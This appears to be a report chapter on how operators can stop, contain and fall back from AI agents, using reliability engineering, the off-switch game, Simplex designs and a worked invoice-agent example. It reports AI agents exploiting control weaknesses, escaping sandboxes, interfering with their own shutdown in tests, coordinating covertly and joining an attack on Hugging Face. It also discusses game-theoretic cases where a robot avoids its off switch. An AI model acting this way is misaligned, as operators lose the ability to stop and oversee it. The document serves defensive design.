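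Two channels that can each stop the agent do best on these figures, but each channel can also raise a false alarm. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* notes that this arrangement improves the chance of shutting the process down but makes false trips more frequent. Suppose each of the firm's monitors raises two false alarms a year. If either monitor can act alone, they cause four needless stops a year. If both must agree, and a false alarm lasts a day before somebody clears it, a needless stop happens only when false alarms from the two monitors start within a day of each other. That happens 2 × 2² ÷ 365 times a year, or about once in 46 years.

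These results depend on the channels failing independently, and real channels share weaknesses such as a power supply or a careless technician. Engineers represent this with a factor called beta, the share of faults that hit all the channels together. For two channels that can each act alone, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, adds the shared faults to the formula as though they belonged to a single channel:

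Probability of failure on demand = ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the fault rate and T is the time between tests. If beta is 10%, the result is 0.011% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%. The second channel then makes a failed stop only nine times less likely, instead of 75 times. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared faults, so adding a third or fourth channel of the same kind would barely help.

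The table applies the same 10% to false alarms. Its last column assumes that the firm really needs to stop the agent once every two years, that a failed stop costs $1 million, and that a needless stop costs $11,750, the figure given earlier for one day with the clerks.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent faults | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Needless stops a year, 10% shared | Yearly cost of both, 10% shared |
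|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 2 | $28,500 |
| Either of two | 0.013% | 0.11% | 3.8 | $45,200 |
| Both of two | 2% | 1.9% | 0.22 | $12,100 |
| Two of three | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.25 | $3,600 |

The most reliable arrangement is the most expensive for this firm because it causes so many needless stops. Requiring two of three channels to agree is the cheapest, as long as the extra monitors cost less than the $24,900 a year they save compared with using one. But if a failed stop costs more than about $390 million, allowing either of two channels to act becomes cheaper than requiring two of three. A frontier developer worried about a catastrophe may therefore reasonably accept frequent needless stops.

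Sharing also has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. exida points out that when both channels must agree, a higher beta slightly improves the chance that a stop works. In the table, the chance of failure drops from 2% to 1.9%. But shared false alarms then cause needless stops that the second channel should have prevented, about one every four and a half years instead of one every 46 years.

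More frequent testing is often better value than more equipment. Testing a single channel every month instead of every year cuts its average chance of failure from 1% to about 0.08%, which is lower than for two channels tested yearly if 10% of their faults are shared. Testing two channels six months apart also helps, because one of them will always have passed a test in the last six months. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops formulas for staggered tests and for tests that miss some faults. For example, if the firm doesn't know that somebody created a second key for the agent in March, its yearly test may revoke only the main key and miss any fault in revoking the second.

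### Faults that are not random

The arithmetic works for valves and relays, which wear out at a fairly steady rate whether or not there is an emergency. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its shared-fault factors on operating experience in the petroleum industry. Operators of AI agents have much less experience to draw on, so the 10% above is only an assumption.

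Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in the script that revokes the agent's keys is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. Two copies of the script contain the same mistake, so their beta is close to 100% and the second copy adds almost no protection. The firm gains more from two mechanisms that have nothing in common, such as its own key revocation and a payment limit in the bank's software.

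The firm can also measure reliability directly instead of relying on a fault rate. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a stop fails less than 1% of the time. At one test every working day, that would take 15 months. As with the payment tests, the result applies only to conditions like those the firm tested.

A capable agent also undermines the assumption that faults in a stop mechanism are unrelated to emergencies. A worn valve is no more likely to stick because the pressure is rising, but an agent pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend may search for ways around the controls, so they are more likely to fail when the operator needs them. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls and so escape a sandbox.

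*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises these organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. Its examples of incidents include unauthorised financial transactions. The failure probabilities in the table are a best case for agents that exploit misconfigurations.

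### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

In a standard example from the process industry, a control system sets how fast liquid flows into a storage tank, and a second system stops the flow if the tank is about to overflow. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, state that their measure of failure on demand applies when the safety system operates independently of the control system. If one computer did both jobs, a fault that overfilled the tank could also disable the protection.

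An instruction to stop depends on the agent it is meant to stop. The agent has to receive the instruction, interpret it correctly and act on it, and the operator wants to stop it because it may be failing at one of those steps. Turner notes that in long tasks an agent may lose important constraints when software routinely compresses its record of the conversation. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

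The firm should therefore be able to stop its agent even if the agent ignores every message. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access and stopped all activity.

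The drill has to cover agents working together. According to an investigation by METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Testing the stop on one agent would have shown little about whether the others could be stopped. If the invoice firm later runs ten agents, it needs to know whether the other nine would take over the invoices of an agent it stops.

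A good mechanism also stops the agent when the mechanism itself breaks. In many chemical plants, a valve stays open only while it receives power, and a spring closes it when the power fails. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a version with two controllers, where the current passes through both output circuits so that either controller can cut it. An operator can similarly give the agent keys that expire. If the agent's payment key lasts 15 minutes and only a separate service can renew it, the agent loses access within 15 minutes if that service stops renewing it for any reason. At its normal pace, the agent could make about 15 more payments before the key expires.

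The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime. Short lifetimes again cause more needless stops, since a brief fault in the renewal service would halt a healthy agent. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, a program standing between the agent and outside services, can add the key to each request without revealing it to the agent. The agent then can't copy the key, and the operator can cut off access at the proxy. The three US agencies apply a similar principle to monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they advise operators to have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it.

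### The off-switch game

Some researchers have asked whether designers could build an AI system that has a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the human, *U*, which is negative if the action is harmful. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

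Acting at once brings *U*, so its expected value is E[*U*], the average over everything the robot considers possible. Switching off brings zero. If the robot waits, and the human allows the action only when *U* is positive, the result is *U* when that is positive and zero otherwise. Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

This follows because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least zero, so its average is at least zero and at least the average of *U*. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

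Suppose the invoice agent is 90% sure that an unusual payment is correct. A correct payment made today earns the firm a $500 discount, and a wrong one loses $2,000. Paying at once is worth 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $2,000, or $250 on average. Waiting for a clerk who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × $500, or $450 on average. An agent acting only in the firm's interests would wait, because waiting is worth $200 more.

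The result depends on the clerk being right. If she wrongly decides a share *e* of both good and bad payments, waiting is worth $450 − $650*e*. An agent that is 90% sure would do better to ignore her if she erred more than about 31% of the time. For an agent that is 99% sure, the limit is about 4%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and error typically unrealistic. It extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

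The main objection is that the robot waits for the human's decision only because it is uncertain what the human wants and might learn more from that decision. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to wait. If it is wrong about what they want, it will be confidently wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Critics call this the "problem of fully updated deference".

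A related problem arises when the robot knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that such a robot may sometimes do better by avoiding the switch, even if it fully shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. For example, the invoice agent might have read a supplier's email that the clerk hasn't seen, and so expect her to block a good payment.

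The game still helps explain why certainty is dangerous in a system that people need to correct. But the inequality assumes that the robot has the same objective as the human, and developers can't yet verify this for a language model. An operator would be unwise to count an agent's expected willingness to stop as one of the channels for stopping it.

### Copies in other places

All of these mechanisms act on a system the operator can find. The invoice firm may have a second copy of its agent on a forgotten test server, with the same keys and bank access. Ending the main process would leave that copy running. Revoking the keys would stop both from making new payments, which is another reason to design the stop to cut off access as well as end processes.

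A copy of the agent software on a stranger's computer is harder to reach, but it still needs a model. If it sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer can close its account. A stranger who also has the model weights, published or stolen, can run the model without the developer's servers. A capable agent might also copy the weights itself. The remaining options are to find the machines and persuade or compel their owner to disconnect them, or to block the copy's traffic at each organisation it tries to reach. Either option may involve several companies and countries. The bills that would require developers to keep a stop mechanism can't give them control over a stranger's hardware.

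For models whose weights are still private, prevention is more promising. The Vanguard USA reports that the three US agencies want operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They recommend allowing network connections only to approved destinations and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The weights of a large model are a very big file, so a gateway that limits outgoing data has a good chance of catching the transfer. A stolen key is only a few dozen characters long, so it could pass unnoticed, but the operator can revoke it.

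## Switching to a fallback or to human control

An operator can safely cut off an agent only if nothing bad happens once it stops. If the software flying an aircraft stops, something else has to fly the aircraft.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away, so until it lands the best substitute is steady flight under simpler controls. A car is in a safe state when it has stopped away from traffic, although stopping in its lane would be quicker. A morphine pump is usually safe when it stops, but a ventilator is not. The invoice agent can safely stop making payments only for a time, because suppliers who wait too long may stop delivering. An operator therefore needs to know both how to reach a safe state and how long it will remain safe.

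*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides a machine's states into operational states, where the machine works normally; mishap states, where it causes damage or injury; and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. A fallback has to take over within that margin.

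### The Simplex design

Sha and his colleagues wanted factories to be able to upgrade their control software without halting production. Factories often protected themselves by running the same program on several computers and following the majority. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded a majority, a bug in the new version could bring down the whole system.

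The alternative was a design called Simplex, which Sha developed further in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- A capable controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe.
- A simple controller, which engineers have proved safe, stands by. It may be slow or clumsy.
- A switch, also proven, watches the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

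The switch repeats its check many times a second. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the switch works out what would happen if the capable controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over permanently. If that could lead to a dangerous state, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The switch only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover the machine, not whether the capable controller is making good decisions. Engineers can therefore use a neural network that nobody fully understands as the capable controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, so it needn't do the same job as the capable one.

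Sometimes software can check a program's result directly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast but unproven program for sorting a list. A second program checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. A steering command is harder to check, so the switch checks whether the vehicle could still be recovered after carrying it out.

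Sha also describes the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is complex and efficient. Its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747's rules can handle.

Having two different controllers doesn't guarantee reliability. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, explains that splitting a development budget between different versions can make a system either more or less reliable. The most important thing is a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going.

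The invoice firm can apply the same idea to time. In the earlier example, a faulty batch of payments is due at 5:00. If the bank needs 15 minutes to place a hold, the firm has until 4:45 to request one. A program that compares the batch with the firm's limits would have to raise the alarm before then. The fallback doesn't need to read invoices to request the hold, so it can be very simple.

### The last moment to brake

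*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car is safe at that instant, but it will hit the wall a second later. The last moment to switch to a fallback or to human control depends on how quickly the car can stop.

Suppose the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car by 3 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the capable controller keeps driving at full speed until the next check, so the total delay before the car starts to slow is 0.3 seconds.

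Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This gives 3 × 0.3 + 9 ÷ 6, or 2.4 metres. The monitor must hand over control whenever a check finds the car closer than that. At three metres, the car has 0.6 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.2 seconds.

The calculation assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance rises to 3.9 metres. A monitor that can't detect whether the floor is wet must always use the longer distance. On a dry floor, the car would then stop at least 1.5 metres before it needed to. In a winding corridor with only 2.4 metres of visibility, its top speed would fall from 3 metres per second to about 2.3, a reduction of about a quarter that would apply every day even though the floor might be wet only once a year.

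A designer can safely recover some of that speed by measuring the floor's grip or checking the distance more often. Reducing the margin without these measurements would also make the car faster, but it would hit the wall when the floor was wet.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control forever (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). Handing control back too soon can make the two controllers alternate so fast that the machine becomes unstable, even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore recommends waiting until the simple controller has had time to steady the machine.

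### A neural network with a simple backup

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles ten times a second. As the rover approached one, the simple controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the rover got closer still, the controller stopped it, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

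The researchers first sent the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the limits prevented a collision. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and the simple controller repeatedly slowed it, but it finished the course without a stop.

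Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the sides of the rover small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They relied on the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second to make the smaller zones safe.

The backup ran on the same computer as the neural network, but in a separate part without internet access, so an attacker who took over the network's part could not easily reach it. The team also ran tests on a pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. In these tests, the switch did not check for commands bad enough to push the pendulum past recovery in a single step, because predicting this took too much computing. No such command occurred in the experiments, but a few experiments on a laboratory device can't show how often one would occur in years of use.

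Some designers now apply the pattern to AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering work, learned agents do the demanding tasks, validated tools serve as the fallback, and a set of rules decides between them. This suits work such as calculating an orbit, which a validated program can do. Usually no simple program can take over reading a messy invoice or writing a contract, so the proven fallback may be to do nothing and call a person.

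The design also depends on working sensors. Crenshaw notes that an early pendulum with a Simplex controller would have fallen if its sensor had been faulty, and that a system can withstand only the failures its developers anticipate.

### How quickly people take over

In many systems the fallback is a person, who usually needs far longer than 0.3 seconds to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take over from an automated car, measured from a warning or the start of a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

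Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take control. The averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the studies gave drivers different tasks. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and presumably saw no need to hurry. In highly urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers who took over for a second time in the same experiment were 1.00 second faster than on their first attempt, which is a good reason to have drivers practice. A few studies suggested that a sound or vibration cut takeover time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning.

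An average is a poor basis for a safety limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions happen among these outliers. If one driver in 100 needed more than eight seconds, a fleet with 10,000 handovers a day would have 100 that took longer than that. The studies also measured how soon drivers acted, which doesn't show whether they did the right thing. Only five of the 129 studies took place in real cars.

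Earlier reviews, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that less than seven seconds was too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that ten seconds seemed adequate. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to bring the car to a stop. It may start immediately if there is a severe failure.

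The stopping distance formula shows how much distance a human fallback adds. The table assumes a speed of 130 kilometres per hour, the highest the amended regulation allows, and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

| What happens | Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple controller brakes | 0.3 seconds | 11 metres | 174 metres |
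| An average driver in the studies brakes | 2.72 seconds | 98 metres | 261 metres |
| The driver does not respond, and the car stops itself | 10 seconds | 361 metres | 524 metres |

A car can't reliably detect a stationary obstacle half a kilometre away, so the regulation requires the system to deal with an imminent collision itself. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the system has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. The driver can then help, but safety doesn't depend on them, which is much safer than having a drowsy driver as the only protection.

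### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when people can switch off a faulty automated function but can't manage without it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The function followed rules written by engineers, and no part of it learned from data.

The function, called MCAS, moved a surface on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

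Pilots could stop MCAS with cutout switches near the throttles. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, they used the switches and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. The next day's crew did not identify the problem. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

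The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. But on the MAX, cutting out MCAS also disabled the electric motor that pilots used to adjust the tail themselves. On the previous version of the 737, one of the two switches cut out only the automatic commands. The Ethiopian pilots had only a hand wheel, which they could not turn because the air pressed so hard on the tail at their high speed. About two and a half minutes later they apparently turned the electric system back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

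Investigators disagreed about how far the crew were responsible. Ethiopia's 2022 report blamed the repeated commands from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that these were a cause, but objected that the report said too little about the pilots, who had left the engines at high power and had not used the electric adjustment enough before switching it off. Both accounts can be true, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to control by hand, but the pilots had to realise this while alarms sounded and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different readings.

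Boeing had counted on pilots to respond quickly and correctly if MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, activated by mistake. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this response had not included the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee added that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, compared with the usual assumption of four seconds, and had called the result catastrophic.

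Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. Both changes make pilots less likely to need the cutout switches. An operator who relies on such a switch should also test what people can still do after using it. For example, if the invoice firm's clerks release payments through the same software as the agent, they could still read invoices after turning that software off, but they couldn't pay them.

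### When the model belongs to someone else

A firm that rents its model may need a fallback even when it has not chosen to stop the system, because the supplier may have an outage, withdraw the model or obey a government order. *First Take*, by Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on such matters, warns that an agent tied directly to one supplier's interface will fail as soon as that supplier goes offline. It adds that the work could also halt if the supplier slows the model down or removes one of its tools. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for a shutdown, after members of the US Congress introduced three bills on controlling AI systems between July and September.

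Gartner says there is a "high probability" of disruption but gives no estimate. The registry of AI outages showed that shorter interruptions are common. A firm has four main fallbacks, and each requires some preparation.

| Fallback | What the firm needs in advance | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the same model | Instructions tested on that version, and the date when the supplier will withdraw it | The supplier's whole service is down, or it has closed the firm's account |
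| Another supplier's model | A contract, tested instructions and permission to send it the firm's data | Both suppliers depend on the same cloud provider, or the fault is in the firm's own files |
| An open model on the firm's own servers | Suitable hardware, staff to run it and the same tests | The model isn't good enough, or the fault is in the firm's own files |
| Manual work | Trained staff with their own access to records and the bank | There is more work than the staff can handle |

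An earlier version of the model is usually the easiest fallback to prepare. When Anthropic suspended its two newest models in June, a customer that had already tested its instructions on an older Claude model could presumably have gone back to it. But an earlier version does not protect against most problems with the supplier itself.

To switch suppliers quickly, a firm needs its agent software to send requests through the firm's own proxy, as Gartner recommends, instead of directly to one supplier. The firm can then redirect the requests to another model, though the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If the invoice firm has already put the second model through the short test against the cost standard, it can switch the same day. It has to repeat the test whenever either supplier replaces its model.

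The standby model can work under the same $5,000 rule and daily cap, but it should have its own keys in case somebody steals the first agent's keys and the firm has to revoke them.

The right fallback depends on why the agent stopped. During an outage, another model can take over. If the agent has been paying the wrong accounts because somebody corrupted the supplier file, a second model reading that file will make the same mistakes. The firm then needs people to check each payment against the original documents.

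### A week without the invoice agent

Suppose the agent stops on a Monday morning and stays off for a week, during which about 2,500 invoices arrive. A clerk handles 50 invoices a day at a cost of $350, or $7 per invoice, so the firm would need ten clerks to keep up. It has kept only six who know the work, and together they can handle 300 invoices a day.

The firm doesn't have to pay every invoice that week. Suppose 500 of them, a fifth of the total, fall due before the weekend, and none on Monday. The clerks can pay all of these on time if they know which ones they are. The firm therefore needs a list of due dates that it can print without the agent. It also needs a record of what the agent has already paid, kept in the accounting system, not just in the agent's memory.

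On Monday the firm waits, because a one-day delay costs less than bringing in the clerks. Its accountants use the time to ask the bank which payments are complete and which are pending. If the agent isn't running again by the evening, the clerks start on Tuesday. The firm should set this deadline in advance, because staff will always be tempted to wait another hour for a repair.

From Tuesday to Friday the clerks handle 1,200 invoices, beginning with the 500 urgent ones. That leaves 1,300 when the agent returns. The agent could process them quickly, but its daily cap of $600,000 leaves room for only about 100 invoices a day on top of the new ones, at an average of $1,000 each, so clearing the backlog would take 13 working days. Raising the cap just after a fault would be unwise. The firm would do better to give the agent the new invoices and keep the clerks on the backlog, which they can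 clear by the end of the second week.

On the earlier figures, this costs $26,750:

- $15,000 for more expensive handling
- $3,750 for the clerks' extra errors, including those from lost practice
- $8,000 for overtime and retraining

Suppose the firm keeps a second supplier's model ready. It is as accurate as the agent but costs $2 per invoice instead of $1, so using it for the week costs an extra $2,500. The firm still saves $24,250 compared with manual work. If testing and maintaining the standby costs $10,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as the firm has a week-long stop at least once every 2.4 years. If the standby would help in only half of those stops, because the rest come from faults in the firm's own files, stops would have to happen about every 1.2 years for it to pay for itself.

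The firm still needs the clerks for stops where a second model wouldn't help. It should have them do the work without the agent for one day every quarter, using only the records and bank access they would have in an emergency. During the drill, they might discover problems that the firm can fix before a real stop, such as expired bank passwords or payments above $5,000 that only the agent's account can release.

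## Deciding when to stop a running system

Keeping clerks and a second model in reserve makes stopping the agent less disruptive for the invoice firm, but the firm still has to decide how much suspicion justifies a stop. It may stop an agent that is working properly or leave a failing one running.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is really failing, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss that a timely stop would prevent, after subtracting what the stop itself costs. If the firm stops the agent, it wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. If it carries on, it loses *L* with probability *p*. Stopping is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

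*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a needless stop costs $20,000, roughly as much as three working days with the clerks, and a timely stop prevents a $1 million mass failure. The threshold is then 20,000 ÷ 1,020,000, or about 2%. If the loss would bankrupt the firm, the threshold should be lower, because the formula treats one loss of $1 million as no worse than 50 losses of $20,000.

### An alarm that is usually false

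Suppose a mass failure happens on one working day in 1,000, and the firm's alarm goes off on 90% of days with a failure and 1% of days without one. In 1,000 days, the alarm will detect 0.9 failures on average and give about ten false alarms. When it goes off, the chance of a real failure is therefore 0.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 8%.

About 11 in 12 alarms are false, yet the firm should stop the agent every time, because the 8% chance that an alarm is real is well above the 2% threshold. Over those 1,000 days, a little more than four years, it would spend about $200,000 on needless stops and prevent $900,000 in losses on average.

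The firm doesn't know that failures happen on one day in 1,000, but a rough estimate is enough. The alarm is 90 times as likely on a day with a failure as on a day without one, so it multiplies the odds of a failure by 90. The threshold for stopping is odds of 1 to 50, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile as long as failures happen at least once in about 4,500 working days, or 19 years.

The answer is more sensitive to the size of the loss. If the agent can release only payments under $5,000, a day of mass failure costs $340,000 and the threshold rises to about 6%, so the firm should still stop. If the clerks would also notice the failure a quarter of the way through the day, the loss falls to $85,000 and the threshold rises to 19%. An alarm with an 8% chance of being right then justifies a closer look, but not a full stop. Restrictions that limit the loss therefore let an operator keep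 a system running under stronger suspicion.

### Holding payments while somebody checks

As a middle option, the firm can hold all outgoing payments for an hour while a clerk compares a few with the original invoices. Suppose this costs $500 and the clerk misses 5% of mass failures, for instance because the originals are forged too. The table shows what each response costs after an alarm, excluding the cost of stopping an agent that really is failing.

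| Response | If the agent is healthy | If the agent is failing | Average, with an 8% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | $1,000,000 | $82,600 |
| Stop | $20,000 | $0 | $18,300 |
| Hold payments and check | $500 | $50,000 + $500 | $4,600 |

Holding payments is the cheapest response whenever the chance of failure is between about 0.05% and 28%. The firm should carry on below that range and stop the system at once above it. The option to hold payments raises the threshold for a full stop from 2% to 28%, but it also justifies acting on much weaker evidence. On a day without an alarm, the chance of failure is only about 0.01%, too low to justify even the check.

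Holding a payment works because a payment, unlike a car on a motorway, can wait an hour. But a hold, like a bypass, leaves the agent's other access in place, so it is a poor choice if an attacker may control the agent.

### Triggers

An operator can judge a trigger by how early it occurs and by how much more often it occurs when the system is failing than when it is healthy.

Fixed limits are the easiest to automate. TechTarget describes "circuit breakers" that halt an agent without human intervention when it exceeds a limit on spending or rate of activity. The invoice firm might stop its agent after three wrong payments in one day. An agent working normally makes one wrong payment every four days on average, so it would reach this limit by chance only about once in 460 working days. An agent that had started to pay one invoice in 100 wrongly would reach it on 88% of days. However, the firm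 may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains weeks later. A limit on something the firm can see immediately, such as the number of payments per hour, works faster.

Changes in a system's inputs can give a warning before any errors appear. In a supplement to a letter on medical AI, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. But inputs can also change harmlessly. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data, found no shift after two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a common blood test. If the invoice firm sees many more invoices in Polish, it should measure the agent's errors on them or send them to the clerks before it considers stopping the agent.

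Reports from users and staff can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they help only if they reach someone who can act. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant what the team had seen was. They repaired the affected software and let the tests resume.

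Some events justify a stop after a single occurrence because a system that is working properly would almost never cause them. If the invoice agent tries to create a new bank key for itself, it should be stopped at the first attempt. OpenAI is developing a list of such behaviours for its own models. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident.

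Losing the monitoring is harder to judge, because it is weak evidence that the agent is failing. If the firm's monitor breaks down for an ordinary reason, the chance of a mass failure that day is still about 0.1%, which is too low for a full stop but high enough for a hold and a check. The danger is much greater if the agent or an attacker disabled the monitor. If we suppose that this causes one in 40 unexplained breakdowns, the chance of a real problem after such a breakdown is 2.5%, which is above the threshold for stopping if the firm cannot hold payments. A firm can reasonably keep its agent running during planned maintenance and stop it when the monitor stops working for no known reason.

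### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because it was giving false alerts. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which changed how fever related to bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision.

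Complaints from nurses prompted the decision. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They compared the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 patient.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
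| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

So the nurses were right that the alerts had increased, but it is less certain that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but it can't by itself explain the 43% rise in the total number of alerts. Many of the new patients were seriously ill with Covid-19, and a warning that they were getting worse might have been correct even if they didn't have bacterial sepsis.

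The committee did not need to settle this question before acting. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patient outcomes. Stopping the system needlessly would therefore probably have done little harm, while the extra alerts were taking up nurses' attention during an emergency. The decision would have been much harder with good evidence that the alerts saved lives.

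### Automatic stops and human ones

A person may be better than a program at telling a real failure from a false alarm, but takes longer. Whether the extra time is acceptable depends on how fast the losses grow.

If a mass failure costs the invoice firm $1 million over an eight-hour day, it costs about $2,080 a minute. With an 8% chance that the failure is real, each minute the agent runs during a check costs about $170 on average. An immediate automatic stop would cost $18,300 on average because the alarm is usually false. A person can therefore check for up to 107 minutes before an automatic stop would have been cheaper. If the agent is stuck in a loop and paying ten times as fast, they have less than 11 minutes.

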